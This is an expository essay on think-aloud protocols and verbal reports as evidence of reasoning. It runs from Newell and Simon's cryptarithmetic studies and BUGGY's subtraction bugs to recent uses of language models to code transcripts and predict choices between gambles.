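A remark such as "four take away three" is evidence about one step of one arithmetic problem. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, began recording what a person said while working through a whole problem. They then modeled that person's reasoning with a computer program meant to go through the same steps.

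### A program's trace beside a student's words

The General Problem Solver, or GPS, worked by means-ends analysis. It compared its current state with its goal, picked out a difference, and searched for an operation that would reduce it. If something prevented that operation, GPS set a new goal of removing the obstacle.

In 1961 Newell and Simon printed a trace of the steps taken by the program GPS beside the words of a student thinking aloud as he worked on the same problem. The problem was to turn one string of logical symbols into another using a fixed list of rules. For much of the problem, the student and the program picked out the same differences and tried the same rules. But at one point the student changed both halves of the expression and then said he should have changed only the left half, and nothing in GPS corresponded to this reconsideration.

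Newell and Simon revised their program when they found a mismatch like this. They first wrote a program that could solve the problem, leaving out anything people cannot do, such as very rapid arithmetic. They then collected detailed records of people solving the same problem, looked for differences, and changed the program to match the people more closely. A record used to revise the program can no longer serve as a held-out test of it.

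### DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

Newell and Simon went into more detail with a kind of puzzle called cryptarithmetic, which fills several chapters of their book *Human Problem Solving* (1972). Each letter stands for a different digit, and the solver has to find digits that make the sum come out right. In the best-known example, the instructions reveal that D is 5:

```
  D O N A L D
+ G E R A L D
-------------
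  R O B E R T
```

Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the analysis works, using a student known as Subject 3. The analyst first cuts the transcript into short segments, each about a single topic. The next step is to define the person's problem space, which consists of the kinds of things the person can know about the puzzle and the operators that produce new knowledge from old. Subject 3 had four operators. He could process a column, assign a digit to a letter, generate the digits a letter might still stand for, or test whether a particular digit was possible. A solver with these operators might begin as follows, counting columns from the right:

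| Operator | New knowledge |
|---|---|
| Process column 1 (5 + 5) | T is 0, carry 1 |
| Process column 2 (L + L + 1) | R is odd |
| Process column 6 (5 + G) | R is greater than 5 |
| Generate digits for R | R is 7 or 9 |

The analyst then draws the session as a problem behaviour graph. Each box represents what the person knew at one moment, and each line leaving a box represents the operator the person applied next. Time runs from left to right. When the person goes back to an earlier state, the analyst starts a new row underneath. For example, Subject 3 processed the second column twice, which the graph shows as a return.

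The graph records what Subject 3 did, but not why he chose one operator over another. To explain his choices, Newell and Simon wrote production rules, each pairing a condition with an action. Under one rule, a person who has just learned which digit a letter stands for finds a column containing that letter and processes it. Newell and Simon put the rules in a fixed order and assumed that at each step the person follows the first one whose condition holds. Almost everyone they studied seemed to have some version of the rule about new digits.

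Newell and Simon's 14 rules accounted for roughly four-fifths of Subject 3's steps. Waterman and Newell point out that an analyst could account for every step by writing a separate rule for each box in the graph, with everything the person knew at that moment as the condition and whatever he did next as the action. Those rules would be useless for any other puzzle. Fourteen rules are too few to copy a long session this way, so they must capture some regularity in Subject 3's behavior.

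Newell and Simon scored their rules against the same session they had used to write them. A stricter test would have been to give the same subject SEND + MORE = MONEY and see whether the rules predicted which columns he chose. Waterman and Newell listed prediction among the tasks of protocol analysis, but in 1971 they thought it was still some way off.

The rules also left part of his reasoning unexplained. They could specify that he would process column 2 next, but not what he would conclude from it when he knew only some of the digits. Researchers had written two procedures by hand to reproduce the session's 70 examples of column processing, but neither fitted them all.

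### Filling in what the person did not say

Analysing one session by hand was slow, and the result depended on the analyst's judgement. Waterman and Newell hoped that a program with fixed rules would be faster and more objective. Their Protocol Analysis System, PAS-I, produced a problem behaviour graph from a transcript that a person had already divided into segments.

PAS-I looked for key words instead of parsing full sentences, because people thinking aloud rarely speak in full sentences. It turned each segment into statements such as "G equals 1", then combined neighbouring statements using its information about the puzzle. If someone said G was 1 and then added "or 2", the program recorded that G must be 1 or 2, since a letter cannot be both.

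The program then had to supply steps the person had left out. Waterman and Newell built in the assumptions that all knowledge comes from some operator and that it stays available to the solver once he has it. Suppose a solver suddenly announces that R is 7. He may have taken G as 2 in the leftmost column, where 5 + 2 = 7, or tried 3 for L in the second column, where 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. PAS-I worked backwards through these possibilities and kept the one whose starting points best matched what the solver already seemed to know.

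This is a sensible way to choose, but the finished graph mixes what the person said with what the program supplied. Another path might fit the same words equally well, and Waterman and Newell had not yet studied how often that happened or how to choose between such paths.

PAS-I also relied on the researchers for the problem space and the list of key words, and they had not yet written a program to find production rules. They thought that a few simple cues, such as pauses and the ends of sentences, would correctly segment about 75% of a transcript. But a written transcript loses some of these cues, so a program reading the words cannot tell "make this a six" from "make this A six", though a listener usually can.

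Waterman and Newell's next version, PAS-II (1973), could handle different tasks and worked interactively with a human analyst. Two years earlier, they had argued for attempting full automation first, because they expected that designers who began by dividing the work between person and machine would leave only the drudgery to the machine.

### Predicting the exact wrong answer

In cryptarithmetic, Waterman and Newell treated mistakes in applying an operator as rare events that nobody could predict. In school arithmetic, mistakes are common and can be very informative. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, invite the reader to work out what is wrong with a pupil who adds like this:

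| Problem | Correct answer | Pupil's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 216 + 13 | 229 | 229 |
| 328 + 917 | 1245 | 1345 |
| 989 + 52 | 1041 | 1141 |
| 66 + 887 | 953 | 1053 |

The pupil carries correctly but never clears the carry. In 328 + 917, the units make 15, so the pupil writes 5 and carries 1. The tens make 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. There is nothing to carry into the hundreds, but the pupil adds the old 1 again and gets 13. A child who counts carries on their fingers could make this error by forgetting to fold the fingers back down. Given 201 + 399, this pupil will answer 700.

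For much of the school year, another boy's teacher thought his mistakes were random. In fact, whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. For a word problem that required 2975 + 1828, he wrote 3191. The units add up to 13, so he wrote 1; the tens add up to 9; the hundreds add up to 17, so he wrote 1 again; and the thousands add up to 3. The teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too, though he had correctly chosen to add. He did the same thing when multiplying, starting 68 × 46 by working out 8 × 6 = 48 and writing 4. A model of how this boy added could predict some of his errors in other kinds of problem.

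Brown and colleagues call such models structural, in contrast to models that describe a pupil by a few numbers. A number such as "60% correct at addition" may be all a teacher needs to decide whether to set more practice, but it doesn't predict which wrong answer the pupil will give, as a structural model does. Because a three-digit sum can go wrong in hundreds of ways, predicting the exact wrong answer several times is unlikely to be luck.

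Brown and colleagues' program BUGGY represented a skill as a procedural network. The network breaks subtraction into parts, such as borrowing and finding the difference in a column, and links each part to the smaller procedures it relies on. It can also hold faulty versions of a part, called bugs. To model a pupil, one replaces a correct part with a faulty one. Running the network as a program then produces the answer a pupil with that bug would give to any subtraction problem. The researchers also used BUGGY as a game in which people practised diagnosing a simulated pupil.

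Some pupils have several bugs at once, and their combined effect can be hard to foresee. Take a pupil who borrows without reducing the next column, and who also writes the lower digit whenever the upper one is zero. The problem is 502 − 137:

| Bugs | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | 365 |
| Zero bug only | 365 |
| Borrowing bug only | 475 |
| Both | 435 |

With only the zero bug, the pupil gets the right answer, because correct borrowing turns the zero in the tens column into a 9 before the pupil subtracts there. The borrowing bug leaves the zero in place, so if the pupil has both bugs, the zero bug takes effect and the pupil writes 3 for 0 − 3. An observer who tested the bugs one at a time would find that neither produces 435, and would have to run them together to see what the combination does.

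There are too many combinations of bugs to test them all quickly. One catalogue from 1981 lists 110 basic subtraction bugs, which can form 5,995 pairs and more than 5.7 million sets of four. BUGGY's diagnostic successor, DEBUGGY, started with single bugs and some common combinations. It discarded those that explained none of the pupil's errors and built larger combinations from the rest. It also allowed for occasional slips, so that one careless 7 − 3 = 5 did not rule out an otherwise good diagnosis.

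By 1978 the group had used BUGGY to diagnose 1,300 pupils from 20,000 answers. These diagnoses fitted answers the program had already seen, not held-out ones.

Brown and VanLehn acknowledge that the catalogue is an ad hoc theory, because they deliberately used as open-ended a language for bugs as they could find. Since researchers can add a new bug for every new error, a good fit is weak evidence about why pupils make these errors. The catalogue also covers only bugs that somebody has already noticed. Feldman, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, built a system that does not need a hand-written list. It infers from a pupil's answers how the pupil may have combined basic skills wrongly.

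### Pupils who change bugs

A correct diagnosis may not stay correct for long. VanLehn reports in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* that a 1982 study confirmed what he calls bug migration, in which one bug replaces another within a short time.

Brown and VanLehn developed repair theory to explain both the bugs and their instability. They proposed that a pupil has learned an incomplete procedure and gets stuck on problems that need the missing part. The pupil then improvises a way to continue, which they called a repair. *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)* quotes VanLehn's explanation that the procedure stays the same, while the pupil may choose a different repair each time.

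Imagine a pupil who can borrow, but has never learned what to do when the next digit is a zero. In 502 − 8, the pupil can't take ten from the 0. At least three repairs are possible:

| Repair | Answer |
|---|---|
| Add ten to the units and take nothing from the tens | 504 |
| Take the smaller digit from the larger | 506 |
| Take one from the hundreds and add ten to the units | 404 |

If a pupil answers the same problem with 504 on Monday and 404 on Thursday, a program that looks for one consistent bug might treat the pupil as having changed. According to repair theory, the pupil's underlying procedure has not changed. An observer who knows where the pupil gets stuck can predict which problems will cause trouble and which few wrong answers are likely, but may not know which one the pupil will write. Held-out likelihood would therefore be a fairer score for this observer than accuracy.

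Repair theory is also easier to refute than the catalogue. It is meant to predict pupils' bugs from the skill itself, so a common bug that no repair produces would count against it.

### Five thousand transcripts of one game

Wrong answers in subtraction are easy to collect and compare, but transcripts remained much harder to analyse, so most think-aloud studies of reasoning had only a handful of participants. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) returned to Waterman and Newell's idea, using language models that can process informal, fragmented speech.

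Researchers asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which the player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides four numbers to make 24. Each person had up to three minutes for each of ten problems. An automatic voice detector checked every 20 seconds whether the person was talking and prompted them to talk if not. After removing recordings with no relevant speech, the researchers had 4,947 attempts from 541 people. They believe this is the largest think-aloud experiment to date.

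A speech recognition model transcribed the recordings, and a language model then turned each transcript into a search graph. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 6 and 9, and someone says, "Six nines are fifty-four, too big. Nine minus three is six, take away two is four, and four sixes." The graph starts at {2, 3, 6, 9}. One branch stops at {2, 3, 54}, and the other goes through {2, 6, 6} and {4, 6} to 24. The graph resembles a problem behaviour graph, except that each node holds the numbers still available instead of the solver's knowledge. A separate program checked the graph for faults, such as wrong arithmetic or the use of a number that was no longer available, and sent it back for correction up to five times.

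To test the coding, two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand. They measured disagreement by the number of changes needed to turn one graph into the other, divided by a figure for the graphs' size:

normalized edit distance = changes needed / (larger number of boxes + larger number of lines)

If one coder left out the branch to {2, 3, 54} in the example, the graphs would differ by one box and one line. The larger graph has five boxes and four lines, so the distance would be 2/9, or 0.22. The graphs from all seven language models tested matched the human coders' graphs less closely than the coders' graphs matched each other. The gap was small for the best models, and a model's graph usually contained the main path to the solution even when it differed from a human's.

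The human coders needed eight and a quarter hours on average for 50 attempts, a rate that would require 816 hours for the full set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model whose coding the researchers used, took less than two hours and cost $74. Its agreement with the human coders shows that it codes transcripts much as people do. Human coders and the model could both still miss steps that the player never mentioned. PAS-I had inferred such steps, but the researchers did not have the coding model do so.

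With so many graphs, they could describe how people generally play. Addition was the most common operation, and division was by far the least common. People who failed had usually tried more operations than people who succeeded. People set a subgoal, such as looking for a 4 because there was already a 6, in only 9% of attempts. When they did, they mostly looked for two numbers to multiply, perhaps because only a few pairs of whole numbers multiply to 24, while many more add up to it. People also repeated each other's sequences of two or three operations much more often than a program choosing legal moves at random would.

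These facts describe the players as a group. Wurgaft and colleagues did not write rules for each person, as Newell and Simon had for Subject 3, or try to predict what a person would do on a new problem. The nearest they came was to show that problems that were hard for people thinking aloud were also hard for a silent control group, with a correlation of 0.79. This is evidence that talking did not change the task much. Their data would still allow a test of prediction. Each person attempted ten problems, so an observer could study nine of that person's graphs and predict the first operation in the tenth, with the most common first operation among all players as the baseline.

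### Labelling the parts of reasoning

Search graphs suit a game with fixed moves, but it would be hard to draw one for someone weighing a moral dilemma. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, instead label passages with general elements of reasoning that they drew from cognitive science. Their list has 28 elements in four groups:

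- Properties that sound reasoning keeps throughout, such as not contradicting oneself.
- Control of one's own reasoning, such as choosing a strategy or noticing that one does not know something.
- Ways of organizing knowledge, such as by cause and effect or in a hierarchy.
- Operations on that knowledge, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier step.

They applied these labels to about 192,000 traces from 18 AI models, and to 1,346 think-aloud reports from people working on 30 problems that the models also attempted. Nearly every element appeared in the models' reasoning text. The main differences were in when the elements appeared and how the reasoner checked the outcome. Models most often started building a solution before setting out what the problem was. For both people and models, successful attempts tended to begin with the reasoner identifying the important features and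 constraints.

The researchers used these patterns to write instructions for the models. For a dilemma, a model would identify the conflicting values, then list possible resolutions, then work out the consequences of each. The strongest models' accuracy rose by 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems and by 18.8 points on dilemmas, but weaker models did worse with the instructions. The order of the elements therefore seems to affect capable models' performance, though the result does not show that an observer who knows the labels can predict a model's answers.

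The labels give some information about whether an answer will be right, more for people than for models. When people went wrong, their reports tended to become incoherent, and they commented more on their own state of knowledge. The models' reasoning text usually stayed coherent even when the answer was wrong. But Li, Kargupta and colleagues needed the trace of an attempt before they could label it, and a label that marks an attempt as probably wrong does not show which wrong answer it led to. For the pupil working out 63 − 29, it would not distinguish 44 from 46.

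## Whether thinking aloud reports the process: experiments

Newell and Simon assumed that what people say while solving a problem comes from the process that solves it. Psychologists have tested this by comparing what people say influenced them with what experiments show influenced them, and by comparing people who talk as they work with people who work in silence.

Many psychologists once dismissed people's verbal reports of their thinking as introspection, though they readily accepted the same people's spoken answers as data. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that a remark is behaviour like any other, and that researchers need a theory of how people produce it, much as a physicist who weighs things needs a theory of the balance. They developed their theory at book length in *Protocol Analysis*, revised in 1993.

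### What short-term memory can supply

According to the theory, short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to or has just attended to. Long-term memory holds far more, but a person has to bring something from it into short-term memory before reporting it. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head will at various moments have the carried 3, the partial product 315 and the total 765 in short-term memory, and can say any of these aloud. Someone adding 3 and 4 has no intermediate results to report, because they retrieve the 7 from long-term memory in a single quick step.

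Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization by how much extra work the speaker has to do. At Level 1, people say what is already in words, as when they mutter numbers during a sum. At Level 2, they first have to put something into words, such as a mental image of a puzzle piece turning. This takes time and may leave gaps in the report, but people should still go through the same steps they would in silence. At Level 3, they have to do more, such as give a reason for every move. People may not normally think of reasons as they work, so having to give them can change what they do next.

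Reports made during a task should also be more reliable than reports made afterwards. New thoughts displace old ones from short-term memory within seconds, and many of the old ones leave no lasting memory. After twenty similar problems, a person may remember a step but attach it to the wrong problem. A person who remembers nothing can still answer a question by working out what they probably did. They can easily say yes if a researcher asks "Did you use a subgoal?", but would find it much harder to describe, unprompted, a particular subgoal that fits the moves they made.

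Some steps are unlikely ever to appear in a report because people don't notice them. People recognize a face without noticing which features they used, and long practice can make other processes equally automatic. In a 1935 experiment, Rees and Israel gave people a series of anagrams whose letters were all scrambled in the same way. When an anagram had more than one solution, people chose the one that fitted the pattern, but they did not report noticing it. Similarly, a pupil who has practiced borrowing in subtraction thousands of times may look at 52 − 37 and say only "fifteen". People also tend to fall silent when a problem becomes very demanding, so a transcript may have gaps at the points an observer most wants to understand.

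### Stated rules and what people did

One early experiment seemed to show that people's reports do not match their behaviour even when they talk during the task. Verplanck and Oskamp asked people to sort cards into two piles and state the rule they were using. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people put 71.8% of the cards in the correct pile but stated a suitable rule only 48.4% of the time, so they seemed to be using knowledge they could not state.

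Dulany and O'Connell showed in 1963 that guessing could explain the difference. Someone who has no idea of the rule will still choose the correct pile half the time. If people know the answer on a share k of the trials and guess on the rest, then

share sorted correctly = k + (1 − k) / 2

A share of 71.8% gives k = 43.6%, slightly below the 48.4% of trials on which people stated a suitable rule. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. However, people who have just announced a rule may feel obliged to follow it.

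A harder test is whether someone else can use the rule. In experiments by Wilson in the 1970s, people learned a concept, wrote down their rule and sorted a set of new examples. A week later, they and people who had never seen the task sorted the same examples using only the written rules. The writers' second attempts agreed more closely with the strangers' sorting than with their own first attempts, so the written rules left out something the writers had known at the time. Still, all the sortings were fairly similar, so the rules contained most of what mattered.

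### Stockings and detergent

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, questioned whether people can report the causes of their judgements and choices. In one experiment, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no.

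In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later answered questions such as "Name a detergent". Those who had memorized the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight pairs of this kind, memorizing the relevant pair raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

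Some of those reasons may have been right. If 10% of students would have given the expected answer without memorizing the pair, then about half of those who gave it after memorizing the pair would have given it anyway. The experiment shows that the pairs influenced the group, but not which students they influenced. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged this kind of problem, and also that some people in the stocking experiment may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

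Embarrassment is a less convincing explanation for the results of a third experiment, which *The Halo Effect* (1977) describes more fully. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke with a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version mostly found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while those who saw the cold version mostly found them irritating. The students who saw the cold version denied that disliking him had affected these ratings. They thought that these traits had made them like him less, which reversed the actual cause and effect.

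### Could an outsider have given the same reasons?

Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people answer questions about their reasons by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a response. If so, someone who knows only the situation should give the same reasons. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file on a job applicant and rate her intelligence, likeability, sympathy for clients and flexibility. The researchers varied five facts, including whether she was attractive, whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk.

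The true effect of each fact was the difference between the ratings of women who had read it and those of women who had not. The women also estimated how much each fact had influenced them. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, estimated how much such facts would influence them. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Judgement | Women's reports and true effects | Women's reports and observers' estimates |
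|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The women were right about what had influenced their intelligence ratings, but so were the observers, whose estimates correlated at 0.98 with the true effects. Most people know that good academic credentials make a person seem intelligent. For the other judgements, the women and the observers made much the same mistakes.

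The observers provide a baseline of the kind used to measure simulatability gain. If an observer who has learned nothing from the target can name the causes just as accurately, the target's report adds nothing to what the observer could already infer. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed crediting people with awareness of an influence only if they report it more accurately than outsiders can guess it. Similarly, a stockbroker who says that earnings matter most to her may be right, but she may only be repeating what she learned in training. Researchers could ask her how much weight the broker at the next desk gives to earnings, and check whether her account of herself predicts her own decisions any better.

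But matching an outsider's guess does not prove that a report came from guesswork. A woman who remembered being impressed by the applicant's credentials would give the same answer as one who merely assumed she had been. The high correlations are also weaker evidence than they appear, because each compares only five pairs of averages, one pair for each fact. Each correlation is therefore imprecise, and is little evidence of whether any individual woman knew something about herself that an outsider did not.

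### Reporting thoughts and reporting causes

The two sides disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and plan, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that, under their theory, these are exactly the things people should be able to report. Think-aloud reports mostly contain such thoughts, whereas Nisbett and Wilson had asked people what caused their responses.

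Shoppers could learn that position influenced their choice of stockings only by comparing choices made with the stockings in different orders. None had done this, so none could report the influence from memory. Ericsson and Simon made the same point about studies that asked people why they had behaved differently from another group. They thought people should report their thoughts and leave the theorizing to the researcher. If shoppers had talked as they examined the stockings, many might have said "not bad, but I'll see the others first" at the left-hand end. An observer who read many such transcripts could have discovered why position mattered, even though no shopper knew that it did.

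The two sides also interpreted a classic problem-solving experiment differently. In 1931 Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold both at once. When people were stuck, he walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that even those who mentioned the hint remembered its effect, because people who had also seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, credited the useless one and denied that the swinging cord had helped. Ericsson and Simon replied that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint. The others said the idea had come all at once, and for them the hint may have passed through short-term memory too quickly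 to be reported.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

Ericsson and Simon also objected that many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review came too long after the event. Delay is less likely to explain the results of a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, they then handed the person the chosen photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. On three of these trials, they used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

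People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those who later said they had suspected something. In the other cases, people explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen did not have. The researchers called this choice blindness. Explanations of swapped and genuine choices were similarly emotional, detailed and certain, so an observer could not use these qualities to identify the invented ones.

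The same group later asked supermarket shoppers to taste two jams or smell two teas, pick a favourite, and then try it again while explaining their choice. When the researchers secretly switched the samples, shoppers noticed the switch no more than a third of the time.

These experiments show that people can give sincere, fluent reasons that had nothing to do with their choice, but not that they usually do. People shown the wrong photograph can easily describe what is attractive about it, but they might remember what they liked if shown the one they chose. The experiments also tested explanations given after the choice, not thinking aloud while choosing. If a person had said "I like her smile" while comparing the faces, a later swap could not have changed that remark.

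### Does talking change the task?

Even an accurate think-aloud report would be misleading if talking made people solve the problem differently. Psychologists call this effect reactivity. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with almost 3,500 participants, that compared people giving verbal reports with people working silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, with a correlation of −0.03. For two groups of equal size, that is a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, or roughly one point on an IQ scale. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked silently. Both kinds of instruction tended to slow people down.

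Experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves disks between pegs, suggest that explaining moves helps because people have to think of reasons, not because they say them aloud. In 1962 Gagné and Smith asked some people to give a reason for each move while they practised. These people found shorter solutions than the others and did better on a harder version afterwards. Wilder and Harvey later found that people who stated their reasons silently to themselves needed just as few moves as those who stated them aloud. The improvement is a problem for an observer, because someone made to think of reasons is no longer solving the puzzle in their usual way.

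The average in the meta-analysis can hide exceptions. Fox and Charness (2009), in *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes*, asked 30 younger and 31 older adults to complete Raven's Matrices, a test of finding the missing piece of a pattern. Thinking aloud raised the older adults' scores by the equivalent of 11 IQ points but did not help the younger ones. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, note that thinking aloud made no difference on three other tasks, including mental multiplication. Fox and Charness suspected that talking helped older people ignore irrelevant information, but found no evidence for this.

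Equal scores also don't prove that talkers and silent workers used the same method, so it helps to compare their steps. Newell and Simon compared seven people who thought aloud while proving logic theorems with 64 who worked silently. Both groups tried much the same steps, including the same dead ends, about equally often. The results were less clear for puzzles with sliding numbered tiles. On the first few, people who thought aloud made more moves than silent ones, who may have been planning further ahead. But the silent group also worked alone and typed their moves into a computer, so talking may not have caused the difference.

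### Faces and sudden insights

Some researchers have found that putting things into words can make people perform worse. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Those who then spent five minutes describing the robber's face picked him out of a line-up 38% of the time, while those who did something else picked him out 64% of the time. The researchers called this effect verbal overshadowing.

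A large group of laboratories repeated the experiment in 2014. When people described the face straight after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later, the description lowered accuracy by only about 4 percentage points. When they described it after the 20 minutes, just before the line-up, accuracy fell by about 16 points. The effect is real, but it depends on timing and is smaller than the original experiment suggested. Participants also had to describe each feature in as much detail as possible, which is very different from saying whatever passes through their minds.

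A 1993 experiment by Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks challenges Ericsson and Simon more directly. They found that thinking aloud made people worse at insight problems, where the solution seems to come suddenly, but not at problems that people solve step by step. In 2004, however, Fleck and Weisberg found no harm from thinking aloud on a well-known insight problem, in which people have to fix a candle to a wall using a box of tacks and some matches. Insights may also be less sudden than they feel. In 1937 Helen Durkin recorded people thinking aloud as they worked on block puzzles, and could always find earlier steps in their reports that led up to the insight.

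### When a think-aloud report is good evidence

A think-aloud report is most reliable when people speak during the task and the researcher asks for their thoughts, not their reasons. The task should involve several steps that are slow enough for people to notice and easy to put into words. Mental arithmetic and logic puzzles suit the method well, but judging faces and skills that practice has made automatic do not. If talking might affect performance, the researcher needs a second group that works silently, and should compare the two groups' errors and intermediate steps as well as their scores.

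When these conditions hold, what people say is better evidence than what they leave out, since a pupil who never mentions borrowing may borrow too quickly to notice. The strongest remarks are specific, unprompted and hard for an outsider to guess. In a class where every pupil has learned borrowing, "I borrowed a ten" is weak evidence, because we would expect to hear it whatever method the pupil used. If one of these pupils muttered "five take away four" over 52 − 37, that would be good evidence of equal additions, because an outsider would not expect the remark.

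## Whether think-aloud text improves predictions of people's choices

If people's words reflect how they decide, an observer who has those words should predict their choices better than one who doesn't. Most experiments that test this use choices between gambles, such as €30 for certain or a 50% chance of €80. Predictions of these choices are easy to score, and decades of research have produced good models to compare them with. The best known is prospect theory, in which people care more about losses than about equal gains and give small probabilities too much weight.

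### Reading off a choice and predicting one

Decoding means working out a choice from what a person says about that same choice. Suppose a man thinks aloud about the gamble above, says "Thirty in my hand is better than maybe nothing", and takes the €30. An observer with the transcript will decode this choice correctly without knowing how the man weighs risk in general, because the remark almost states the choice.

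In a prediction task, the observer must say whether the man will take €30 for certain or a 90% chance of €40 before the man has said anything about the offer. He might refuse all risk, or he might accept a one in ten chance of getting nothing. His earlier remark helps only if the observer can turn it into a model that covers the new gamble.

Accurate decoding shows that people's words agree with their choices and that the observer understands the words, but not that the observer could predict an answer to an unseen problem. Both tasks are easy to confuse because researchers often describe each as predicting choices and report the results as a percentage correct.

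### Transcripts from the same trial

Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Predictive Performance and Learning Efficiency of Large Language Models*, asked 72 students to think aloud before each of 19 choices from the 1979 paper that introduced prospect theory. They gave language models each pair of gambles with the transcript from that trial and asked which gamble the student had chosen. GPT-4 was right 83.0% of the time with the transcript and 51.1% of the time without it, which is about chance.

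This experiment tested decoding, because the students spoke just before they pressed a button and nothing in the design stopped them from announcing their choice. The baseline was also very low. Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff found in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* (2026) that prospect theory is right about 75% of the time on a similar set of gambles. Compared with that baseline, the transcripts would improve accuracy by about 8 percentage points instead of 32.

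Nearly all the language models given transcripts also predicted choices better than prospect theory, expected utility theory and two neural networks, all four of which Xie, Xiong and Wilson had fitted to the students' other choices. But the fitted models predicted each choice from the gambles alone, without what the student had said about it.

A second experiment, with 468 people who each made 60 to 100 choices, had the same imbalance. Llama 2 reached 69.4% accuracy after training on 5% of the available data, and prospect theory needed about 85% of the data to do as well. But Llama also had the transcripts from the test trials, so it may have needed few examples because it was learning to interpret people's remarks, which is easier than learning how people weigh risks.

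*Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* (2025), a later paper by the same three researchers, analyses 44,038 pairs of transcripts and choices. It reports that language models with think-aloud text outperform classic cognitive models and neural networks, and concludes that the text contains information missing from the choices alone. This again appears to be decoding, since each transcript is paired with the choice it is about. The data may not be new, because 468 people making 60 to 100 choices each would produce about 28,000 to 47,000 transcripts, a range that includes 44,038.

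They also report that think-aloud text generalises across people with only a few examples. That would be prediction if the language model saw only the new person's gambles, but decoding if it also saw their words. They attribute the result to shared patterns of thought. Knowing these patterns would help an observer predict people in general more than it would help them predict any particular person.

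The stated aim of *Text2Decision* (2023), an earlier system from the group, was decoding. The researchers trained it on the wording of the gambles, then used it to infer which option a person was leaning towards from their think-aloud text.

To test whether think-aloud text improves predictions, researchers could give a language model a student's transcripts and choices from 18 trials, then show it only the gambles from the nineteenth and have it predict the student's choice. The baseline would be the model's prediction when it is given the 18 choices without the transcripts.

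### Reasons written after the choice

Fuławka and colleagues tested decoding and prediction separately. They asked 86 people in Berlin to make 20 choices between gambles, 16 of them from the 1979 paper, and played out one choice per person for real money. Participants did not think aloud while choosing, but after each choice they typed how and why they had made it, typically in about 27 words.

The researchers listed 47 possible reasons for preferring one gamble to another, and stated each in words and as a formula that picks an option. One of their problems offers a choice between a 0.1% chance of €6,000 and a 0.2% chance of €3,000. Someone who goes by the largest prize will pick the first gamble, and someone who goes by the chance of winning will pick the second. Someone who goes by the most probable outcome will have no preference, since both gambles will most probably pay nothing.

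A language model, Qwen3, read each explanation and rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that the person had used each reason. The researchers counted a reason as present if its rating was at least 80, which gave a median of seven reasons per choice. They then counted how many of those reasons favored each option. The option with the most reasons in its favor matched the person's choice 94.7% of the time.

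That figure measures decoding. The researchers told Qwen3 to ignore any statement of the choice itself, which makes their test stricter than Xie, Xiong and Wilson's. But people can still reveal their choice indirectly, for example by writing, after taking a guaranteed sum, that there was no risk of getting nothing. A separate analysis that inferred the choice directly from the text, without identifying reasons, was right 84% of the time.

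To test prediction, the researchers set aside four of each person's choices, along with the explanations for those choices. They counted how often each reason appeared in the remaining explanations and gave the more frequent reasons more weight in the vote. They repeated this with 5,000 random divisions of the data.

| Evidence used to predict a choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reasons that people gave across all problems | 65.1% |
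| Reasons that the same person gave on other problems | 65.1% |
| Reasons that other people gave on the same problem | 76.3% |
| Prospect theory, fitted to these participants | 73.1% |
| Prospect theory, with values published in 1992 | 74.8% |

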